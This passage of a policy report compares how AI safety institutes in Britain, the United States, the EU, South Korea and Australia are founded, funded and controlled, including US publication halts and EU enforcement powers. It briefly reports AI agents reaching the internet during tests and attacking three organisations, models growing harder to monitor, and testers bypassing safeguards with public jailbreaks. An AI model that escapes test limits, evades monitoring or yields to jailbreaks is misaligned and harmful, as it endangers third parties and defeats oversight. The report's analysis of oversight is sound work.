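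During the same months, a Commons committee was trying to meet the institute and gather evidence to finish an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director on 7 September that a July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date AISI then proposed fell in a recess, when members would be away. The delay may have had innocent causes, since it covered the summer break and changes of department and director.

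The problem here was accountability, because civil servants normally speak to committees on behalf of ministers and AISI therefore has no separate duty to Parliament. A statute could have required its head to report every year and to appear on request. That might have produced a quicker reply, although Commons committees can already summon witnesses and this one wrote a letter instead.

AISI's leaders have also changed often. Oliver Ilott was director in November 2024. Beaumont (2025) wrote *Our 2025 year in review* as director a year later, after only a few months in the job, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. Hanretty and Koop would count such turnover as a sign of weak independence. But there is no evidence that ministers pushed anyone out. Ilott became the science ministry's interim head of AI, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging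 tech DG*. In June 2026 he briefed people considering applying for his old job.

Until September 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would give up both full-time roles for personal reasons, become the institute's vice-chair and advise the government's AI taskforce on security. AISI thus lost its full-time chief technology officer during the dispute with Washington.

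These overlaps give AISI direct access to the Prime Minister, which an arm's-length body might lose. They also make it hard to separate the institute's judgement from the government's. The minister for AI thanked Leung both for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. A statute could bar the institute's senior staff from holding other government posts and give its head a fixed term.

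Such rules work only if the drafters include them in the statute. ARIA, a public agency that funds research, has had its own act since 2022. Yet its chair, Matt Clifford, another former AI adviser to a prime minister, took a lobbying job with Anthropic in 2026 and intended to stay on as chair. In the same House of Commons letter, the chair of the science committee called this a clear conflict of interest.

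### More money and a letter to the Prime Minister

In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120m for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the money is spread over three years, it will raise the institute's £66m annual budget by about 60%. The same package was meant to expand British AI companies, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

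Cutting a body's budget is one way ministers can punish it for being awkward, but here they increased AISI's budget, and they needed no statute to do so. The increase is weak evidence of how they would treat an institute that had embarrassed them. A founding act could make retaliation more visible, for example by giving AISI its own published budget line, but Parliament approves spending every year and could still cut the budget.

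On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They believed that, on the current course, AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but again stressed their uncertainty.

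*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the directors as saying they knew of no method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques could keep more capable systems safe.

The next day, Burnham read from the letter at the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he called AISI "a global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it. He then set out four principles for AI, including independent checks on developers, to begin a search for international agreement.

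The letter shows the advantage of being close to ministers. AISI's warning reached the head of the government, Parliament and the public in about a day. The letter is a much weaker test of whether AISI can publish what ministers would rather keep quiet, because this warning suited Burnham's plans. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's agenda for its G20 presidency. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) at 3.14pm and the letter from the AI Security Institute ten minutes later. A legal duty to publish would have made no difference that day, but it would matter if a prime minister wanted to withhold a letter.

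### Did staying out of regulation win trust?

AISI's defenders argue that it gained its access, staff and influence because it isn't a regulator. The minister told the Lords in June 2026 that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access". TIME also reported that AISI had won the industry's respect and hired prominent researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People inside the institute add that a government needs its own experts if it wants any say over AI, whatever powers it takes later.

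The record supports much of this. Three years after the meeting in Downing Street, and after a change of governing party, AISI was one of the few organisations that could test Mythos and Fable before release. Voluntary access lasted better than a sceptic might have predicted in 2023. The only publicly known interruption began with the White House, and no developer is known to have shut AISI out over a critical finding. However, the record would look the same if AISI had softened its findings to keep its access, and this is hard to rule out because most of its results are confidential.

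It is also unclear how much AISI's lack of powers contributed. The companies made their promise to a prime minister in person, and they get skilled testing free. Researchers might have joined a statutory body just as readily for the same pay and work. Developers' trust also gave AISI only limited protection. It did not give AISI's findings any force in June, and it could not keep AISI's access open in September, when Washington objected.

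The defenders mainly argue against giving AISI enforcement powers, but a statute need not include them, and the American accident board's statute doesn't. Parliament could give AISI a right of access, fixed terms for its leaders and a duty to publish, and give another body any power to block a release.

Developers might become more guarded with a tester that could compel them to cooperate. They give AISI what it describes as privileged access to their development approaches, and a statute could not easily list everything they share informally. A law would therefore do better to set a minimum level of access and leave AISI free to negotiate for more.

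## The American institute, 2023 to 2026: what executive creation allowed

The American institute is as old as the British one and also lacks a statute, but it has served two presidents who wanted different things from it. Since 2023 officials have given it three names, rewritten its mission and moved its leadership closer to the White House, all without a vote in Congress.

### A quick start inside the standards agency

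President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and on November 1 the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which studies measurement and helps industry write voluntary standards. NIST had done similar work. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), NIST had been testing facial recognition software since 2017. Companies submitted their products voluntarily, and NIST ranked them by accuracy.

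In February 2024 the department formed a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations to help write guidelines. In August OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements promising the institute access to their major new models before and after release.

The institute published its first test results that autumn. A report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered biology, cyber-attacks, software development and safeguards. Testers got past the safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks. A second report found OpenAI's o1 more capable than four comparison models in some areas and less capable in others. This report appeared 13 days after the full version of o1 went on sale, although OpenAI may have seen the findings sooner.

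The institute did this with very little money. Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump administration, wrote in National Review that the institute had taken $10m from a federal fund for upgrading government technology (*How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*).

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, tried with others in 2024 to establish and fund the institute through an appropriations bill. That October, AI companies also wrote to ask Congress to put the institute into law. Neither effort had succeeded when Biden left office, so the next administration could do almost anything it liked with the institute.

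### A new name and a new purpose

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order and gave officials 180 days to review everything done under it. The institute survived the review, but in June the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

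Much of the work stayed the same. The centre remained in NIST and would still write guidance, test models and sign voluntary agreements with developers, concentrating on cyber-attacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave it the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That job can conflict with testing. If the centre reports that an American model is dangerous, a European regulator can cite the report to justify rules that the centre is supposed to oppose.

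Reports on Chinese models caused no such difficulty. The centre published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026.

The administration became more interested in testing American models as they grew more capable. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to ExecutiveGov, developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which helps testers measure what a model can do rather than how reliably it refuses.

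The number of companies with agreements rose from two to five under a president who had revoked the founding order. But later in May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements and gave no explanation.

### The White House takes charge

In April 2026 the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House removed Burns after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

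Also in April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office later asked companies to withhold new models from Britain.

On June 2 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

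There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted that the NSA had an important role but wanted the centre to keep publishing where possible. In a letter of June 26, he argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only sent a copy to the Commerce secretary, whose department the centre belongs to, which suggests that Cairncross and Kratsios were running the centre by then.

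The pause had at least one exception. The news section of the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. One case doesn't establish a policy, but a halt that exempted reports on Chinese competitors would suit the administration's economic aims better than it would protect secrets about hacking.

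### Who decided about Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off the models for everyone. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

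The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In that explanation, he did not say what the danger was or what Anthropic had changed.

The government's AI testers had little to do with the outcome. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. But by Transformer's account, the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders. The centre also had little part in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT 5.6. The safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI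 published for these models list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by the American centre.

Next the White House began to influence which customers could use a model. Anthropic had chosen which organisations could use its Mythos cybersecurity model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. In July CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

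In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released it by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. But Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

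Congress has not created a regulator for frontier AI, but the executive branch exercised some of a regulator's powers in 2026, when it took two leading models off the market and reportedly vetted the customers for others. It published no criteria for these decisions, so a developer would have found it hard to know in advance what would satisfy the government. The officials who could stop a model were not the ones with the technical expertise, and nothing required them to consult the testers or explain any disagreement with them.

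### What the Associated Press found

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page says the new term better captures the technology's promise. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

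More importantly, The Information reported on October 12 that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official says that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

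ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, describes the centre's condition a month later:

- Two former government officials said that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to an office of the White House. They spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff.
- The centre had had no permanent leader since Fall resigned. The head of NIST was doubling as its acting director.
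- It had stopped publishing its research, and people had been leaving.
- It received $10m a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that someone might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. The story gives no example of an altered finding. Others argued that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

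Anonymous former officials may have grievances, but their account fits The Information's, which cites current officials in both the White House and the Commerce Department. The word "informally" matters because an informal request leaves the organisation chart unchanged and doesn't create a document for Congress to question, as a written transfer of authority would.

The British institute's letter to the Prime Minister gives some support to the argument about prominence, but the American evidence so far does not. Kratsios and Cairncross had been involved in managing the centre since April, yet the administration paid little attention to its tests in June. Any benefit would have to come from the October move, which is too recent to judge.

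In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy, as his AI czar and the head of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's agencies hold intelligence that testers may need, but they usually keep their conclusions secret, so his appointment makes a return to regular publication less likely.

### What changed and what lasted

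| | AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | CAISI, from June 2025 | CAISSI, since autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Tests, research and guidelines to reduce safety risks | Tests for security risks, help for American industry, opposition to foreign rules | Nearly the same, with "SI" in place of "AI" |
| Leadership | A director within NIST | Two directors in 2026, one for four days and one for about three months | An acting director who also runs NIST |
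| Reporting line | NIST and the Commerce Department | The same, plus two White House officials from April 2026 | Informally, a White House office |
| Publication | Reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Reports on Chinese models, then a halt in June 2026 | Research still halted in November 2026 |
| Developers with agreements | 2 | 5 | Voluntary agreements remain part of the mission |

The technical work lasted best. In July two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whom Winfree had singled out for criticism in 2024, was still its head of AI safety. The centre remained small, with less than a third of AISI's staff, which would mean fewer than 70 people. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15m, counting the $10m that Congress appropriated and half of a two-year, $10m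 loan.

The centre mainly lost influence. A customer could read its report on an American model's weaknesses in December 2024, but not in November 2026. Developers may still learn from the tests in private, which would be useful, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

### Did executive creation make it fragile?

The centre was easy to change because the executive branch had created it. Lutnick rewrote its mission with an announcement, and the public learned from a newspaper that publication had stopped. If an act of Congress had fixed the centre's functions and required it to publish, the administration would have had to get the act amended or openly break the law.

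But the lack of a statute doesn't explain everything that happened. Trump took control of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission despite its statute. A statute for the AI centre would have saved Burns's job only if it had protected the director from dismissal and the courts had upheld that protection.

### Did flexibility keep it alive?

On a more favourable reading, the centre survived because it was easy to change. A new administration that disliked the phrase "AI safety" could drop it, add work on Chinese models and keep the same engineers. If an act had tied the institute to Biden's aims, Trump's officials might have left its posts empty or asked Congress to abolish it. Because the centre survived, it already had engineers and relationships with developers when the White House became worried about frontier models in 2026.

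This seems right about 2025, but the institute's survival alone is weak evidence for it. At the rates estimated for other American agencies, about seven in eight agencies created by executive action would have lasted this long under an unfriendly president. A simpler explanation than flexibility for the growth in agreements is that the models had become more dangerous and officials wanted to know what the models could do.

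The same flexibility that let Lutnick keep the testers in June 2025 also let the White House silence them a year later. A founder who relies on this flexibility is betting that later officials will find the body useful, and those officials may find it most useful if its findings stay private.

### Was it ever lawful?

Winfree raised a more basic objection in National Review in 2024, arguing that Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute. Winfree also argued that AI companies were trying to choose their own regulator, and considered their letter to Congress a classic case of regulatory capture.

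The institute probably had a right to exist. In 2020 Congress passed a law telling NIST to research ways of measuring AI systems and to support voluntary standards, and departments often create offices to do work that Congress has already assigned to them. The institute also wasn't a regulator, because it couldn't compel a company to submit a model or stop a company from selling one. Winfree's objection that it had no right to exist would have been correct if the institute had tried to do either without a new law.

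The complaint about money was stronger, because an agency that finds its own funds escapes one of the legislature's main controls. Congress has since partly addressed this by appropriating up to $10m for 2026, but about a third of the centre's money that year still came from the technology fund that Winfree mentioned. Winfree also said the institute appeared to be benefiting from $337m meant for rural broadband, but nothing so large appears in its later budgets.

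Companies may well want a friendly body in place before a stricter one arrives, and in 2026 OpenAI again asked for more money and support for the centre. But a free and voluntary test does little to keep out smaller rivals, so the companies seem to be seeking some easy credibility more than the barriers to entry described in Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. The capture argument would be stronger if Congress made the tests compulsory and expensive.

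Winfree's concern about power without authorisation applied better to the White House than to the institute. The reported vetting of customers had no published legal basis, whereas export controls rest on a statute.

### The House committee's bill

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The vote came about two weeks after news of the halt to publication, so members of the president's party were supporting the centre while the White House was restricting it.

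Obernolte called $20m "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to authorise $100m, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer adds that a procedural rule prevented the committee from authorising more than $20m. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on the number of specially hired technical experts. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, so the centre would still need an appropriation every year.

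According to Transformer, the bill would let the centre keep doing its current work with more stability, which might help it recruit. The bill would also commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some legislators have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth. The bill would not require developers to provide models, nor would it require officials to respond to test results. Other bills would create a regulator.

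The committee's vote shows bipartisan support for the centre, but similar support in 2024 did not produce a law. To become law, the bill would have to pass the full House and the Senate, and the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto.

### What a statute can still protect after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Four days after the committee's vote, the Supreme Court narrowed what any such law could achieve. Its ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended removal protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Trump had dismissed one of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 for being out of line with the administration's priorities. She sued and won in the lower court, but lost in the Supreme Court.

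According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president. If Congress created an AI regulator with five commissioners serving seven-year terms, a president could dismiss them all on the first day.

The ruling left some exceptions open, and Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress carry no executive power. A body that only measures models and publishes the results might claim to be one of them, but the claim looks weak. Michigan Public reported that Roberts's examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, not ordinary agencies. The Federal Reserve is also a poor precedent for a new body, because its special treatment rests on its history. The National Constitution Center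 describes the separate ruling on a Federal Reserve governor as narrow, because it was based on the administration's failure to let the governor contest the dismissal.

Any exception would probably get harder to claim as the body gained powers. A tester whose findings automatically blocked a release would be exercising something close to executive power. American legislators may therefore have to choose between giving the body regulatory powers and keeping a slim chance of protecting its leaders from dismissal.

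The Court also left open the status of agencies in the legislative branch. Congress could put a testing body there, alongside its auditor, the GAO, and outside the president's direct control. The body could report to Congress and publish its findings, but it probably could not enforce rules, and intelligence agencies might be slow to share secrets with it. It would also depend on Congress alone, as the Office of Technology Assessment did until Congress closed it.

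For a body that stays in the executive branch, Congress can still protect several things other than its leaders' jobs:

- **Existence and functions.** A president could not lawfully abolish the body or drop a required kind of test by order.
- **Publication.** The law could require a public summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, with a classified annex for details that would help attackers. A missed deadline would be plain to everyone.
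- **Access.** The law could oblige developers to provide models, so that the tester would not have to please them.
- **A reply.** Officials who restrict or approve a model could have to state in writing what the testers found and why they agreed or disagreed.
- **Appointments.** Congress could require technical qualifications and Senate confirmation for the director. That would make it harder to install a loyalist, although presidents can often fill a vacancy with an acting official for months.

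None of these would stop a president from dismissing a director who published an awkward report, and the threat of dismissal might be enough to make a director soften one. The duties would also need someone to enforce them. The Protect Democracy Project had both a freedom-of-information law and an agreement with the government to rely on, but still did not get the key documents it wanted. Congress could make the publication duty harder to ignore by withholding part of the Commerce Department's budget until the reports appeared.

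## AI safety bodies elsewhere, with and without a law behind them

Britain and the United States have bodies that test AI models without a statute behind them. In the European Union, one body both tests models and enforces a law on the companies that make them. South Korea wrote its institute into law but gave the legal powers to a ministry. Australia announced an institute just as it dropped plans for a general AI law.

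### The EU AI Office, founded ahead of its law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. Negotiators had agreed on the Act less than seven weeks earlier. According to the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the Commission wanted to start preparing for the law as soon as possible.

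The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission could investigate breaches, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The office had therefore existed for about two and a half years before it could compel developers to comply.

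The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, works under that department's annual plan and has no legal existence of its own. Under the Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, references to the AI Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission", so the office's powers legally belong to an institution led by politicians.

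The office also has to promote AI. Its founding decision tasks it with supporting faster development and use of trustworthy AI and contributing to Europe's competitiveness. The American Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double duty, but the conflict may work differently here because most leading AI developers are American. An official who wanted to help European companies might be too strict with them.

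The Commission first staffed the office by moving people from other work in the same department. When the enforcement powers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across that unit and the regulation and compliance unit, and says the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027.

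That would still leave them well short of the 160 or more supervisors that the nonprofit Pour Demain recommended for 2030, a figure cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain campaigns for full enforcement, so its figure may be high. But Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff by June 2026 without any statute behind it. The Commission did not build a large testing team, even though it knew for two years that legal powers were coming.

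### What the office can demand from a developer

The office's powers over general-purpose models form a ladder:

1. It can require documents and information.
2. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.
3. It can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives.
4. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
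5. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15m, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation when the developer's information is not enough to show whether it is obeying the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

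The European Commission set out the details of its powers in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. It can demand a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal the tests. British officials had to drop their request for weights and negotiate the rule on logs.

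The Commission can fine a developer for refusing, by up to €600m if the company has €20bn in annual sales. In the access game, that is a large *R*, the cost of refusing. But the developer will discount it if it doubts that the Commission would impose the fine.

The office can also use outside testers. The Commission must consider whether a tester shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether it has had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. Having such ties does not automatically disqualify a tester. An automatic ban would exclude many of the best private evaluators, whose experience comes from working with developers.

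A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a serious risk. An alert gives the office grounds for an evaluation, but the office decides whether to carry one out. The Commission appointed the members for two years, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), and a member who hopes to serve again might hesitate to embarrass the Commission. The appointments also came late, only two months before enforcement began.

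The largest gap concerns unreleased models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can block a launch in an emergency, but it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and that serious damage is likely. Before a release, it will often have to get that evidence from the developer's own reports. AISI, by contrast, regularly tests unreleased models but has no right to see them.

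### The first four months of enforcement

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

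In October the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack and to Anthropic, whose agents had also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

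By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. The exemption for research could decide the outcome, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers them.

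This is a modest start, but not especially slow for an authority that must give companies a fair hearing. For example, it must give a developer at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings. AISI can test a model in less time than that. The EU procedure is better suited to deciding whether a company broke the law than to making a decision about a model due for release next week.

An open letter to EU leaders from Pour Demain and other groups, which Uuk summarises, adds that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Until the office tests models regularly, it will rely on companies for information almost as much as the American nuclear regulator did before Three Mile Island.

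The EU did postpone other parts of the Act. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, delayed most rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. It left the powers over general-purpose models on schedule and extended the office's supervision to many AI products whose maker built the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include AI for law enforcement, border control and the courts. National authorities supervise most other systems.

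### The case for an enforcer outside the Commission

The European Commission enforces digital laws against American companies while it negotiates with the American government over trade and security. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, argue that this makes the Commission easy to pressure. In 2025, after American tariff threats, it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under its competition rules for large platforms. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be independent, but it doesn't require the same of the Commission when the Commission enforces digital law.

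*The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, uses a simple game to show how an agency could help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that enforcing a rule is worth 3 to the EU and costs the United States 2, and that an American tariff would cost each side 5.

If the EU enforces the rule, retaliating would raise the American loss from 2 to 7, so a US government that cared only about these losses would not retaliate. But if it convinces the EU that it will retaliate anyway, the EU expects to lose 2 by enforcing the rule, so the Commission does better by giving way. An independent agency would enforce the rule regardless, so the threat would gain the United States nothing.

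The game leaves out the EU's lawmakers. An American government that can't influence the agency can still demand that the EU amend the law, and the Digital Omnibus shows that the EU will amend the AI Act quickly when it wants to. An agency would at least make that concession public, because the EU can't change a law without a public vote, as it can when delaying an investigation.

Bruegel nevertheless advises against moving AI enforcement to an agency for now. It would first move enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, where it thinks the political pressure is greatest. The AI rules are still changing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared. Bruegel fears that the Commission would lose the experts it needs for the next revision if they moved to an agency.

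An agency would also take years to build. The EU created an anti-money-laundering authority in 2024 and expects it to take about four years to become fully operational. The EU's highest court limits how much discretion the Commission can hand to an agency. It has relaxed those limits, however, and the technical parts of AI supervision would probably fit within them. Governments are reluctant to pay for a new body or give up powers to it, according to *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

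Commission insiders defend the present arrangement by citing the benefits of keeping policy and enforcement in the same institution. Zenner and Koomen reply that the AI Office and the Commission's platform teams have struggled to coordinate even on shared problems such as deepfakes. They would turn an existing EU executive agency, which manages health and digital programmes, into the enforcer to avoid building one from nothing. Full independence would come later, through a change to the EU treaties.

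Bruegel's reply is about timing and does not defend the Commission's independence. But it conceded in March 2026 that there was no evidence yet that the Commission had enforced its digital laws wrongly, partly because nobody can easily count the cases it never opened. The AI Act requires an assessment in 2029 of whether the EU needs an agency, and by then the office will have a record to judge. In the meantime, the Commission could give its testers a right to publish their findings before commissioners decide what to do about them. This would provide some of the benefits of separation without a new organisation.

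### South Korea: an institute in the law, powers in the ministry

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a government-funded laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. As in the EU, the government founded the body when it could already expect a law.

Article 12 of the Act lets the science minister operate a safety institute and lists its tasks, such as analysing risks and developing ways to evaluate models. It doesn't require the minister to have an institute, so a minister could probably shrink it without breaking the law. The article doesn't give the institute a right to examine a developer's model.

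The Ministry of Science and ICT holds the powers. Developers of the largest systems must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the minister. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials to inspect a company's premises and order the company to stop or correct the violation. Large foreign developers must appoint a representative in South Korea, which matters because most frontier models come from abroad.

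The penalties behind these powers are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The duties for large systems start at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the ministry said at the outset that no existing model met all the criteria. A developer could ignore the institute at little cost but may not want to offend a ministry that also distributes subsidies and computing power.

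A company that has met equivalent duties under certain other laws, such as those on medical devices, does not have to meet them again under the Act. This avoids duplicate reviews, although a medical regulator may know little about the general-purpose model inside a device. The ministry is also responsible for making South Korea a leading AI power, so the institute serves a regulator with a strong interest in promoting AI.

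### Australia: an institute instead of a general law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia and other governments promised to cooperate on AI safety science, but Australia did not announce an institute until 25 November 2025. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the government promised A$29.9m for it. Its job is to test and monitor advanced AI, advise ministers and help existing regulators judge whether their laws are keeping up with AI.

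Australia's AI Safety Institute cannot compel anyone to do anything. In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, possibly to be set out in a new act. But the National AI Plan, which the government published a week after announcing the institute, relied on existing laws instead.

The sequence fits the worry that an institute can replace legislation. But in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, had already recommended pausing work on the guardrails, so ministers might well have dropped them even without an institute.

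Existing regulators can fill some of the gap. In October 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, legally required four providers of companion chatbots to explain how they protected children. An institute with good technical staff could help such a regulator ask better questions. No Australian regulator has a similar power to require answers about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

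### Japan, Canada, Singapore and India

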